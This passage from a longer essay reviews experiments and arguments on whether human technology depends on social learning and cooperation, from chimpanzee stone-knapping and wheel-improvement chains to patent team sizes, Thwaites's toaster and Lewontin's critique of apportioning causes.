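*Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of whether chimpanzees can also start knapping without a teacher. The 11 chimpanzees, four at a sanctuary in Zambia and seven at a zoo in Norway, had cores, hammers and a box of food tied shut with a rope, much like the one in the German study. Those at the zoo also had a container with a silicone cover to cut through. None of the chimpanzees made a flake, and none used the flakes that a human had made for them.

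A few apes have done better after being shown what to do. An orangutan called Abang cut the rope with a flake after watching nine demonstrations, in one of which his keeper guided his hand. After seven demonstrations of knapping, he made flakes himself. The bonobo Kanzi, whom researchers had trained to use language, learned from human demonstrations how to make flakes and later found his own method, throwing the core at something hard. These apes were all enculturated, meaning that humans had raised them with human objects and plenty of human company.

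The chimpanzees' failure suggests that a human who knaps without instruction draws on some ability that chimpanzees lack. This would count against crediting human technology entirely to social learning, since both species had the materials and a reason to use them, and neither had a teacher. But the difference in results might come from upbringing as well as from species. Every human in the German study had grown up among human tools, whereas Bandini and colleagues had deliberately looked for chimpanzees that had not (eight of the 11 certainly hadn't, and they couldn't establish the history of the other three). Growing up with people does seem to matter a great deal for apes. In one study that Bandini and colleagues cite, apes that had done so were better at choosing a working rake.

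The zoo's safety rules may also have made the task harder, because the chimpanzees had to use a 2.2-kilogram concrete hammer on a chain. Chimpanzees may not be the best stand-in for a common ancestor, either. Snyder and colleagues report that untrained orangutans have spontaneously broken stones by striking them against a fixed surface, one of the four techniques used by the human participants in their study.

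### Baskets, and the advantage of more time

Knapping experiments mostly measure how slowly a skill gets worse. To test whether people could improve a tool without being taught, Zwirner and Thornton gave 190 volunteers scissors, 13 everyday materials and five minutes to build a basket that would carry as much dry rice as possible over five metres. In total, 180 volunteers worked in chains of six, and the other ten each made six baskets alone. The table shows the results. Its breakage figures exclude the first basket in each series, because its maker had nothing to learn from.

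| What the builder could learn from | Series in which the last basket carried more than the first | Later baskets that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Other people's finished baskets and how much rice each had carried | 8 of 10 | 14 of 50 |
| Watching other people build | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Spoken advice from earlier builders | 7 of 10 | 1 of 50 |

The baskets carried more and more rice in all four conditions, and the conditions did not differ significantly. People who saw only finished baskets copied the materials less faithfully, but their baskets improved about as much. They often switched materials when the previous basket had done badly, which suggests that they were thinking about what had gone wrong. Teaching still helped. Baskets made by people who had been taught almost never broke, and six of the ten best final baskets came from the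 chains with teaching. The paper's subtitle therefore describes teaching as "useful but not essential".

The comparison was slightly unfair to the people who watched others build, because nobody told them how much rice the earlier baskets had carried. Zwirner and Thornton discuss an experiment with the opposite problem. Volunteers built devices out of clay and reeds to hold up a weight, and the devices improved along chains where people could watch one another but not along chains where they saw only the results. But the people who saw only the results did not know which devices had worked. It seems that learners may not need to see how somebody made a thing if they can see how well it works.

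Each of the ten people who worked alone did about as well in six attempts as a chain of six people did with one attempt each. This is a problem for the view that improvement requires a group. The chains did not show cumulative culture by its strict definition, because one person could do the same in half an hour of building.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) examined this comparison with a computer game. Players combined six basic resources to discover simple tools, used those to discover better ones, and eventually carved totem poles for points. The 570 participants included people who played alone in four separate 25-minute sessions, chains of four people who each played one session, and groups of two or four who could see one another's discoveries throughout a session. A person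 starting a new session received a record of how to make everything discovered in the previous one, but had to make those things again.

The people who returned alone did better than both the chains and the groups after 50 minutes of total playing time, and again after 100 minutes. They spent less time recovering earlier progress. After three sessions, they needed about 3 minutes of the fourth to match their own previous progress, while the fourth person in a chain needed almost 9 minutes to match the third person's. People in the groups wasted time making the same discoveries as one another.

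Derex and colleagues doubt that this is a fair test of social learning, because it gives the solitary player four times as much practice as anyone in a chain. In real life no one gets several lifetimes, but a chain of people can continue after its first member dies, even if each handover loses some skill and takes some time. On this account, social learning is needed because human lives are short, and a person with unlimited time might do better without handovers. That gives social learning an important role in human history, but a more modest one than its advocates sometimes claim.

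### Improving a wheel without understanding it

The people who changed materials after making a bad basket seem to have used what psychologists call *technical reasoning*, an individual's ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and how they act on one another. But a tool might also improve without anyone understanding it, if people make changes more or less blindly and keep those that work. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) designed a task to distinguish between these two explanations.

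The task uses a wheel with four spokes that rolls down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carries a weight, and participants choose how far from the centre to put it. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, two things affect the wheel's speed. The first is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to spin. Moving the weights towards the centre lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel goes faster. The second is the position of the centre of mass, the wheel's balance point. The wheel accelerates more if its centre of mass starts high. Participants can't get the full benefit of both, because raising the centre of mass means leaving some weight further out, which makes the wheel harder to spin. Few people could work out the best arrangement in their heads.

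Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person. To test their understanding, everyone also judged which wheel would go faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. As Derex and colleagues had predicted, the wheels got faster along the chain while people's understanding stayed the same.

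In another condition, people could also write their successors a theory of how the wheel worked. The theories did not noticeably change how fast the wheels improved. Most people wrote about only one of the two factors, and their successors then explored that factor and neglected the other. Derex and colleagues conclude that complex technologies can emerge from small improvements over many generations and need not result from better causal reasoning.

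François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and came to a different view. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues summarise their results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). People who reproduced a predecessor's wheel improved their technical reasoning, and people who worked on the wheel without any information from others also came to understand it better. Those who did not actively work on it understood it less well. Osiurak and colleagues accept that social learning matters, but argue that people need technical reasoning even to learn a technical principle from someone else.

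The Lyon team had changed the test slightly by removing the option to answer that two wheels would be equally fast, so anyone who was unsure had to guess. This makes it hard to compare scores between the two laboratories, but it wouldn't explain why some people in Lyon learned more than others.

Högberg and colleagues then ran a version in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. A third of the chains followed the original rules, with theories included. In another third, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked, and in the remaining third, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. These changes made no clear difference. In every condition, the fourth person in the chain got the wheel close to its maximum speed.

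Högberg and colleagues also measured understanding by scoring each written theory from 0 to 4 according to how much it got right about the two factors. These scores rose over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. But scores on the test with pairs of wheels showed no relation to the speed of a person's wheel or the quality of their theory. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed because building wheels gives people no practice in comparing pictures of them. If they are right, participants in the original experiment may have understood more than their test scores indicated.

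The theory scores are also a problem, because each person after the first had read the previous person's theory, so a good theory might be partly a copy. Better theories and faster wheels could then appear together late in a chain even if the theories did nothing to make the wheels faster. The original experiment is stronger on this point, since it compared chains that passed on theories with chains that did not.

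Blind trial and error probably doesn't fully explain the results either. In the Gothenburg version, each of the four weights had 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. Four people with five tries each can test only 20 of them, yet chains got close to the maximum by then, so the participants must have been making sensible guesses. Högberg and colleagues noticed that people kept to a reasonable range of arrangements from the beginning, and they suspect that everyone brought some general knowledge of weights and wheels to the task. Someone can notice that the wheel went faster when a weight moved inwards, and move it a bit further, without being able to explain why this works.

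Högberg and colleagues go further and conclude that social learning can't be separated from either technical or causal reasoning, and that the three probably evolved together. Their experiment wasn't designed to establish this. Every chain in it passed on both arrangements and theories, so they had no group that learned without others to compare with the rest, and no way to switch off anybody's reasoning. What they observed is that participants used both at once. That fits the idea that the two are inseparable, but it also fits the idea that they are separate abilities that people usually combine. (What inseparability of this kind would imply for technology and cooperation is a further matter.)

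They acknowledge other limits of the task. Participants set the weights on a computer while an experimenter moved the real ones, and many did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. All had a Western education and some acquaintance with physics. The last person in each chain wrote a worse theory than the person before, probably because there was nobody left to read it. Högberg and colleagues think the experiment can't represent how early humans learned to hunt with a bow, because those learners would have handled the materials since childhood and depended on the bow for food.

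### Looking for technical reasoning in the brain

In the wheel experiments, researchers inferred what people were thinking from what they did. Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues tried a more direct approach in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (2025), using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Their team included Osiurak, who led the Lyon wheel study.

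Volunteers in a scanner watched three kinds of video about making a tool. Observation videos showed a person making the tool. In teaching videos, the person also pointed at important parts and gestured to help the viewer. Reverse-engineering videos showed only the tool at three stages of completion. For comparison, volunteers also watched someone move objects around.

Bluet and colleagues expected all three types of tool-making video to activate two areas on the left side of the brain that earlier studies had linked to technical reasoning. One is area PF, in the parietal lobe. *The cortical thickness of the area PF* had already reported a link between the thickness of this area and performance on tests of physical understanding. Bluet and colleagues also expected only the teaching videos to activate areas that people use to work out what others are thinking.

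Area PF was active when people watched tool-making with or without teaching, and the second technical area was clearly active in the teaching condition. Teaching also activated a region on the right side of the brain that helps people recognise when someone is trying to communicate, but not the other areas involved in thinking about minds. Bluet and colleagues take this to mean that the learner reasons about the object while the teacher directs the learner's attention to the parts worth reasoning about. If so, learning from a teacher involves technical reasoning as well as social ability.

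The reverse-engineering videos activated neither of the technical areas. This is a problem for the theory, because working out how a finished object was made would seem to need technical reasoning more than any other task does. Bluet and colleagues think the videos probably failed to get people to reverse-engineer anything, because volunteers saw each stage for only a few seconds and couldn't take the tool apart. They may be right, but if those areas had been active, they would presumably have counted it as support for their prediction. The scans also can't show that activity in these areas helped anyone learn, because volunteers only had to say whether a video showed tool-making and did not try to make the tools afterwards.

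### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

These experiments bear on an older argument about how humans survive. The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the idea that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". On this view, people overcome the defences of plants and animals by reasoning about cause and effect. They can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. Pinker's version also includes language and cooperation, which let people share what they learn and make intelligence more useful. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that humans occupy a "cultural niche", because the tools people depend on are too complicated for anyone to design by reasoning. Boyd was also one of the researchers on the original wheel experiment, so its prediction that wheels would improve without people understanding them better came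 from the cultural side of the argument.

Part of the disagreement is about which stage to explain. Perry, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Not by transmission alone*, define an invention as a behaviour that an individual has never performed before or seen anyone else perform. They call it an innovation if it spreads through a group and becomes established. Social learning can spread an invention and keep it in use, but it can't explain where the invention came from, except when someone copies badly and produces something new by accident. They complain that researchers on cultural evolution have studied how behaviours spread much more than how they begin.

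Invention does not always require understanding. Perry and colleagues list accidents and copying errors as sources of new behaviour, alongside trial and error and sudden insight. Human inventors also rely heavily on new combinations of existing things, which the collective brain account emphasises. The camera phone, for example, combined two devices that already existed and that engineers already understood. A person combined them, but most of what that person used came from others. People could therefore credit the camera phone to reasoning or to culture, depending on which part of its history they looked at.

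The cultural side's best case is a technique that works even though its users can't say why, such as the preparation of cassava. Cassava, also called manioc, is poisonous unless people prepare it in a long series of steps, many of which have no obvious purpose. Henrich argues that communities have passed the procedure down for generations without understanding the reasons for each step. Someone who kept only the steps they could justify might poison their family, so in a case like this faithful copying is safer than individual reasoning, even for a clever person.

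*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* offers a good reply for the reasoning side. The paper grants that people can copy a technique without understanding it as long as conditions stay the same. But the usual material may run out, or people may need an old tool for a new job. Someone who knows why the technique works can then tell which parts to keep and which to change, while someone who knows only the steps has to start experimenting again, which could be dangerous with food that might be poisonous.

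The cultural side can answer that copying also adapts to change, if some people try something different and others notice who is doing best. That takes time and enough people to make the mistakes. The wheel task doesn't show how much understanding would help, because the track stayed the same and every try produced an exact speed within seconds. Researchers could improve the test by changing the slope or the wheel halfway along a chain, without telling people how to adjust. If understanding is as useful as the reasoning side says, chains with accurate theories should recover faster than chains that had only inherited good settings.

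## Why does making complex things take many people?

The volunteers who built baskets learned from earlier builders, but each made a whole basket alone. Someone who has learned a skill can keep using it after the teacher has left or died. Hardly anyone makes an engine alone, though. Engine builders rely on other people for steel, bearings and fuel, and they still need those people to do that work however much they learn from them.

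### How a group can know more than its members

Suppose there are 100 skills worth having and each person has time to learn 20. If everyone learns the same 20, the group has only those 20. Five people who learn different things can cover all 100, but the group loses 20 skills whenever one of them dies. If fifty people divide the skills evenly, ten people know each one, so a few people can die without any skill being lost.

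Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that people began to divide up knowledge when they were still hunter-gatherers. They use the term "network memory" for know-how that a group stores across many people, none of whom could recreate all of it. As this know-how grows, people specialise and come to depend on others for what they never learned themselves. Migliano and Vinicius call this a "social ratchet" because they think a group can't go back once it has started. The process produced shamans, honey gatherers and elephant hunters, and later doctors and IT specialists.

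Their field evidence comes largely from the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Central Africa. They report that one BaYaka population together knew 32 medicinal plants, but that no individual knew them all. This example comes from *Knowledge-Sharing Networks in Hunter-Gatherers and the Evolution of Cumulative Culture* (2016), for which Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues asked 219 people in four camps whether they knew each of 33 plants and what they used it for. The researchers then compared every possible pair of people to see whether their answers matched.

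Knowledge of medicines ran in families. Being married raised the odds that two people reported the same medicinal use by 61%, while living in the same camp raised them by only 6%. For plants used in foraging or tied to social rules, living in the same camp raised the odds by 84% and marriage made no clear difference. This makes sense for something like fish poison, which several families use together. (The effects are smaller than they sound. Marriage added about 7 percentage points to the chance of agreement about a medicine, and sharing a camp added 0.3 points for the other uses.)

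The BaYaka evidence shows that people divide knowledge among themselves, but not that they have to, since a determined person could surely learn 32 plants. Migliano and Vinicius infer that total know-how at some point became too large for anyone to master, which is plausible once hunting, toolmaking, ritual and everything else are included. Their claim that specialisation then became irreversible is also an inference, because nobody has observed a group of hunter-gatherers trying to reverse it.

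Dividing up knowledge helps only if people can reach others who know what they don't. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, and Migliano and Vinicius report that a hunter-gatherer may see over 300 men use tools in a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee. Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (*Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, 2020) used wireless sensors to map who spent time with whom among the Agta of the Philippines, then simulated how innovations would accumulate over those networks. In the simulations, know-how accumulated faster because families clustered in camps and people often moved between them. Separate camps can develop different techniques, which visitors can then bring together.

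Other networks can outperform the Agta ones. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* reports a different model in which a karate club outperformed an Agta network of about the same size by 48%, and an academic department outperformed another by 70%. This is probably because the club and the department had fewer connections between people, which fits the earlier point that people who are all in touch can become too alike.

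### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) applies a similar idea to modern inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. Nobody is born knowing what earlier inventors discovered, so as know-how accumulates, each new inventor has more to learn before adding anything. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

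Jones's example of the second option is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public-records website. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed fields between consecutive patents, which became about 6% less likely each decade. He left out teams because a specialist can move to a new field by joining colleagues who already know it.

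He also compared fields and found that drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices had only 1.41, as one would expect if drugs require more knowledge. But people started inventing at almost the same age in every field, averaging about 29 in 31 of 36 categories, which is odd if some fields take much more learning than others.

Jones explains this with a model. Let D be the depth of knowledge in a field and b the share of it that one inventor learns. The inventor then learns an amount bD, and the education costs:

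cost = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive constant, so learning more always costs more. People choose their field partly by what it pays. If one field paid better for the same education, more people would enter it and duplicate one another's work until the advantage disappeared. Jones shows that inventors in all fields then choose the same total amount of education, so bD is the same everywhere. In a field twice as deep, each inventor therefore learns half as large a share. Someone who covers half of a field needs at least one colleague to cover the rest, and someone who covers a quarter needs at least three. As D grows over time, inventors study for longer, but not by enough to keep up, so their shares shrink and their teams grow.

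Patents are an imperfect record of who did what, and Jones concedes that the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample. Teams could also have grown because communication became cheaper or because it became customary to name more of the contributors. But patents that build on a larger number of earlier patents tend to have larger teams. The burden of knowledge predicts this pattern, and a general change in naming customs would not explain it.

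Scientific papers show the same trend. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in the 45 years to 2000. The cost of laboratories can't be the whole reason, because the share of papers with more than one author also rose in mathematics, from 19% to 57%, and in the social sciences, from 17.5% to 51.5%. In the 1950s, the most heavily cited papers in science were more likely to come from people working alone. By 2000, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that the share of papers with more than 20 authors, across six fields, rose from 0.41% in 2010–2014 to 0.97% in 2023–2025.

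### One man's toaster

Patents and papers list only the people who had the ideas. Someone also has to dig up the materials, refine them and make the parts. In 2009, a London design student called Thomas Thwaites took apart a toaster he had bought for £3.94 and tried to make a copy by himself from raw materials. Usborne (2009), in *How to make a toaster*, counts 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* gives 157 parts, perhaps because it is hard to say what counts as one part.

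Thwaites got iron ore from a disused mine and built a furnace out of a chimney pot, a dustbin and a leaf blower. The furnace produced a magnetic lump that shattered when he tried to shape it with a blowtorch and a hammer. He then smelted the ore in microwave ovens, destroying three of them. For plastic, he asked BP for a jug of crude oil, but the company wouldn't supply less than a tanker. He tried to make plastic from potato starch, but it fell apart, so he melted down a baby seat dumped near his home. He extracted copper from the water in a Welsh mine and cut mica out of Scottish rock with a penknife. The nearest nickel mine he could find was in Siberia, so he got nickel by melting Canadian coins he had bought on eBay.

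After nine months, Thomas Thwaites had 28 parts for his toaster, which cost £1,187.54 according to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009). When he plugged it in, it ran for about half a second before the heating element melted, although the Dezeen article calls it a working toaster.

In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2010) admits that he "cheated quite a lot" while trying to build a toaster from scratch. He had meant to use only pre-industrial methods but soon found this impossible. He also took trains, consulted Wikipedia, and used microwaves, coins and a baby seat that other people had made. Even his failed toaster therefore depended on many people besides him.

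Part of Thwaites's trouble was lack of know-how. He had an old book on smelting and advice from experts, but still couldn't make workable iron in a furnace. Some of what a smelter knows may be tacit, meaning that the smelter can't fully put it into words. Lack of time is a separate problem. Replying to readers, Thwaites discusses a friend's story about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to build a smartphone and is limited only by how quickly one person can move. Thwaites doubts that such a person could finish the phone in a lifetime. If he is right, someone with all the necessary know-how would still need other people, or machines that could do their work.

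Thwaites's toaster project was an art student's stunt, and a trained metallurgist would have done better. He also made the task harder by copying a mass-produced design. Several people pointed out to him that anyone can toast bread over a fire. The project is good evidence that one person can't easily reproduce an industrial product, but it doesn't rule out one person finding another way to do the same job.

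### What keeps specialists working for one another

The economist Leonard Read made a similar point about pencils in an essay that Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025) summarises. Specialists who never meet supply the cedar, graphite, lacquer and glue, and even the pencil company's president contributes only a tiny part of the know-how.

Someone can copy a neighbour's fishing net after a good look at it, even if the neighbour doesn't know or objects. A pencil maker needs the graphite miner to keep digging and to send graphite that is as good as promised. The miner needs to be paid, and both of them have given up growing food on the assumption that somebody will sell them some. Any of these people could stop, cheat or demand more. A division of labour counts as cooperation in a way that copying a tool does not, because people have to coordinate what they do and each needs a reason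 to keep doing it.

One such reason is exchange with a partner one expects to meet again. Migliano and Vinicius describe *hxaro*, a system of gift exchange in the Kalahari Desert. A person keeps up to 15 partners, some of them 100 miles away, and about 70% of people's possessions come from these exchanges. Partners often live in different environments, so they can offer different goods and skills. Someone who accepted gifts and gave nothing back would presumably soon run out of partners.

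People also cooperate because they share rules and fear punishment. The BaYaka believe that certain plants are poisonous only to liars, and Salali and colleagues group such beliefs with the norms that help camps settle conflicts and punish cheats. They did not test whether the belief makes anyone more honest, but it could deter a liar even without witnesses. Industrial societies have courts, contracts and reputations to protect. They also have money, which Harari counts among the fictions that let strangers trade. A government can also assemble specialists under one command, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs.

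Cooperation in this sense can be friendly, commercial or brutal, as long as people do their separate parts of the work. The miner doesn't need to care whether anyone gets a pencil, and slave owners have used force to run elaborate divisions of labour.

Learning can depend on cooperation too. Migliano and Vinicius argue that chimpanzees often fail to copy complex skills because dominant animals don't tolerate others close enough to watch. Teaching requires more than tolerance, since it takes up the teacher's time. Among the Agta, adults teach youngsters to hunt octopus by hunting with them, and the adults benefit because the group catches more. These lessons are both social learning and joint work, whereas taking apart a dead stranger's boot to learn how it was made is only social learning.

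### What one person or a small team can still do

Teams have grown, but larger teams don't necessarily have better ideas. In *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) searched about 88 million papers for new scientific concepts and 6.6 million US patents for new categories of technology. Larger teams were less likely to introduce either, except that papers with two authors did so more often than papers with one. Such novelty was rare at any team size, with about 0.5% of papers and 2% of patents introducing something new.

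This is compatible with larger teams getting more citations, because a paper that thoroughly develops an existing idea may be more useful to other scientists than one that proposes a new idea. The pattern may also reflect how people choose their teams, since someone with a strange idea may struggle to find nine colleagues who want to spend a year on it.

Working alone may be becoming more common again. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, finds that the share of papers with one author on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, fell steadily for a decade and then rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 12.9%, compared with 10.7% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of the archive's main subject areas. Generative AI is an obvious possible explanation, since it can do some of what a co-author used to do, but author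 counts alone can't establish the cause. It is also too early to tell whether the longer trend towards teams has ended.

An inventor who is the only person named on a patent probably still bought the metal, instruments and electricity from other people. Small teams can be very good at invention in a society where millions of others supply what they need, but their success doesn't show that they could manage without those people.

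Finished products separate users from makers more sharply. Jones points out that physical goods change hands easily, while each person has to absorb knowledge slowly. The £3.94 toaster works for a buyer who has never smelted metal, and it would also work for a thief. Neither has to know the makers or win their trust. How long the owner can do without other people depends on the product. A good knife may last for decades, but a toaster stops working as soon as nobody is running the power station.

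## Does social learning make technology and cooperation the same route?

Making a technology can require cooperation that using it does not. A stolen toaster, for example, would not exist without its makers, but it works without their help. Those who argue that technology and cooperation are a single route to power overlook this difference. They reason that the two cannot be separated because people learn know-how from one another and use it in groups.

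Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "separate" means. Technology and cooperation might not be separate because technology could never have arisen without people who taught one another and worked together, because it gives nobody power today unless people keep working together, or because nobody can work out how much of human power comes from each. Someone can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

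Even all three together would not make technology and cooperation the same thing. A heart soon stops without lungs, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a person's life each organ provides. But they are still separate organs, and heart failure needs different treatment from lung failure.

### Dependence in origin

A technology depends on other people for its origin only if nobody could have developed it alone, even with plenty of time, suitable materials and a good reason to try. Stone flakes don't meet this standard, because volunteers in Germany worked out how to make them without instruction. Nobody has run such a test for engines or computer chips, but the case for dependence is strong because one lifetime is too short to learn everything that goes into them.

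Even simple tools can be hard to invent. Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn (2016), in *Animal and human innovation*, describe a task that researchers first gave to New Caledonian crows and later to children. A small bucket sits at the bottom of a tall, narrow tube, and the child has to bend something like a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift it out. Children approaching eight have difficulty inventing the hook, but much younger ones readily make it after watching somebody else. In another study in the same review, three-quarters of children and adults chose to learn from others when they could have worked alone. This preference doesn't show that they needed help, and five-year-olds who chose to work alone did very well.

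The premise that know-how is socially transmitted also needs qualification. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's view that people usually learn from a mixture of social and environmental sources, and seldom copy one person closely. He calls this hybrid learning. A master can tell an apprentice where to strike a stone, but the apprentice learns how hard to strike it partly from the stone. Each learner therefore gets some of the know-how from the material rather than from other people. This doesn't refute dependence in origin, which requires only that other people's contribution was necessary.

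A bigger gap in the argument is that learning from people isn't the same as cooperating with them. The wheels that Högberg and colleagues tested got faster along each chain, although the participants never interacted with one another. For this experiment they deliberately defined social learning narrowly, as a one-way process, so their conclusion that it is inseparable from technical reasoning doesn't cover joint work.

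Real technologies have involved a lot of joint work. For example, other people fed apprentices and kept the peace long enough for them to finish their training. Evidence from history and from studies of how people divide up know-how makes it very likely that most things more complicated than a stone flake originally depended on cooperation.

Cooperation probably also depends on know-how. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) suggests that know-how helped cooperation to evolve because people could trade it. Someone who teaches a neighbour to build a trap still knows how to build one, so they lose little by teaching it in return for a favour. Reader and colleagues describe a similar loop in modern innovation, in which people invent a device, set up organisations to exploit it, discover new uses for it while doing so, and then design further devices for those uses.

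The histories of technology and cooperation are therefore closely linked, but that doesn't settle whether either still needs the other. Builders need scaffolding to put up a stone arch, but the finished arch stands without it.

### Dependence in use

We can test for dependence in use by imagining the other people gone and the technology still in place, then asking how much power remains and for how long. The result varies greatly between technologies. Hunters with thrusting spears have to get within a few metres of a large animal, so they are safer in a group. One person with a rifle can kill the same animal from a safe distance and keep hunting until the cartridges run out. A power station needs a trained crew every day.

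A technology can be indispensable to a whole species without requiring cooperation. Sterelny (2023) cites the primatologist Richard Wrangham's argument that cooking transformed how the human lineage eats and digests food. If so, human bodies depend on fire, but one person can light a fire and cook on it alone.

How much people need to cooperate to use their technology also depends on what they are trying to do. One person with a rifle could perhaps keep wolves out of a small valley for a season, but keeping them out of a whole country for a century takes farmers, hunters, gunsmiths and probably a government to pay bounties. For human dominance on the present scale, then, using technology depends almost entirely on cooperation, which is the best evidence for the view that the two are a single route.

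However, it is evidence about who does the work now, and that can change. A large wheat harvest once needed a crowd of reapers, and now one driver can bring it in with a combine harvester. The driver still depends on other people, who now make the machine and supply its fuel. But a machine took over the reapers' job, and nothing about how they learned to reap prevented that. Even if Migliano and Vinicius are right that the division of labour is irreversible, it doesn't follow that people must always do every job.

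### Dividing up the credit

Someone who accepts all this might still think it makes no sense to ask whether technology or cooperation did more for humans. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gives the best argument for this view in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, connect the article with his long battle against biological determinism, roughly the view that genes fix the differences between people.

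Lewontin distinguishes two questions that people often confuse. The first asks which of two alternative causes produced a result, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes interacting with the environment. This question has an answer, at least in principle. The second asks how much each of several causes contributed when they worked together. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. He thinks it would be just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

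If humans needed technology and cooperation at the same time, neither alone explains their rise. People who ask which of the two was responsible tend to treat them as alternatives.

Some invented numbers show why it has no answer. Suppose a society's power equals its know-how multiplied by its coordination, and that each can rise from 1 to 10:

| | Coordination = 1 | Coordination = 10 |
|---|---|---|
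| **Know-how = 1** | 1 | 10 |
| **Know-how = 10** | 10 | 100 |

Raising know-how alone takes power from 1 to 10, a gain of 9. Raising coordination alone also adds 9. Raising both takes power from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. The two separate gains add up to 18, so the remaining 81 can't be attributed to either one alone.

Asking which rose first doesn't help. If know-how did, it added 9 and coordination then added 90. If coordination rose first, those figures are swapped, although the resulting society is the same. Averaging the two histories gives each factor 49.5, and economists use a similar rule to divide the profits of a joint venture. Such a rule can settle a fair split between partners, but it doesn't show which cause did more.

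In the example, each factor multiplied power by ten, so someone who counts in multiples could still say that the two contributed equally. That works only because the formula multiplies the two scores. If a society's power instead equaled the lower of its two scores, raising either one alone from 1 to 10 would add nothing, while raising both would add 9, and that whole gain would come from the combination. Nobody knows which formula better describes human societies, or what units would measure coordination.

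Scientists who run into this difficulty often ask about variation instead. For example, they ask how much of the variation in height between people goes with variation in their genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. A historian could likewise check whether powerful societies stand out more for their technology or for their organisation. Lewontin's objection to this approach is that the answer depends on which cases happen to exist.

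If power is know-how multiplied by coordination, then in a region where every society has a know-how of 5 and coordination ranges from 1 to 10, power ranges from 5 to 50 and coordination explains all of the variation. In a second region, where coordination is 5 everywhere and know-how ranges from 1 to 10, know-how explains all of it. Historians in the two regions would reach opposite conclusions about which factor matters, though the same formula holds in both.

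Such results also don't predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the causes. Suppose there are four societies, one for each number in the table. The variance of their power (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 1,635. If know-how rises to 10 in the two societies that lack it, two societies have a power of 10 and the other two have 100. The variance increases to 2,025, even though all four now have the same know-how. Lewontin makes the same point with graphs of genes and environments, where removing one source of variation can increase the total variation.

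He recommends studying what biologists call the norm of reaction, which lists the result of each combination of genes and environment. The table above does this for the invented societies, so we can use it to answer a different question, which is how much better coordination adds at a given level of know-how. For someone with a know-how of 10, raising coordination from 1 to 10 increases power from 10 to 100, a gain of 90. For someone with a know-how of 1, the same improvement adds only 9.

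So even if there is no fact about what share of human power came from coordination, there may still be a fact about how much coordination would add to the power of a newcomer with a given amount of know-how. People who worry about a takeover usually need to know the latter. They can't learn it by working out coordination's share of human power from history, but that doesn't make it unknowable.

Lewontin's argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the two routes are one, because it assumes that two different things interact to produce the 81 units. If know-how and coordination were the same thing, no society could have a lot of one and little of the other, and two of the four cells in the table would be empty.

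### Sterelny's combined explanation

The closest precedent for the single-route argument comes from a debate about why human intelligence evolved. Defenders of the social intelligence hypothesis attribute it to the demands of living among clever companions and rivals, while defenders of the ecological intelligence hypothesis attribute it to those of finding food and getting at it.

Sterelny (2007), in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, agrees with the social side that the external environment can't be the whole explanation, because a less predictable climate affects many species but only the human lineage developed such unusual thinking and cooperation. But he disagrees with those on the social side who leave ecology out. On his account, humans evolved in response to conditions that earlier humans had made, a process biologists call niche construction. Humans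 created a new way of getting food that was itself social and changed their social lives further.

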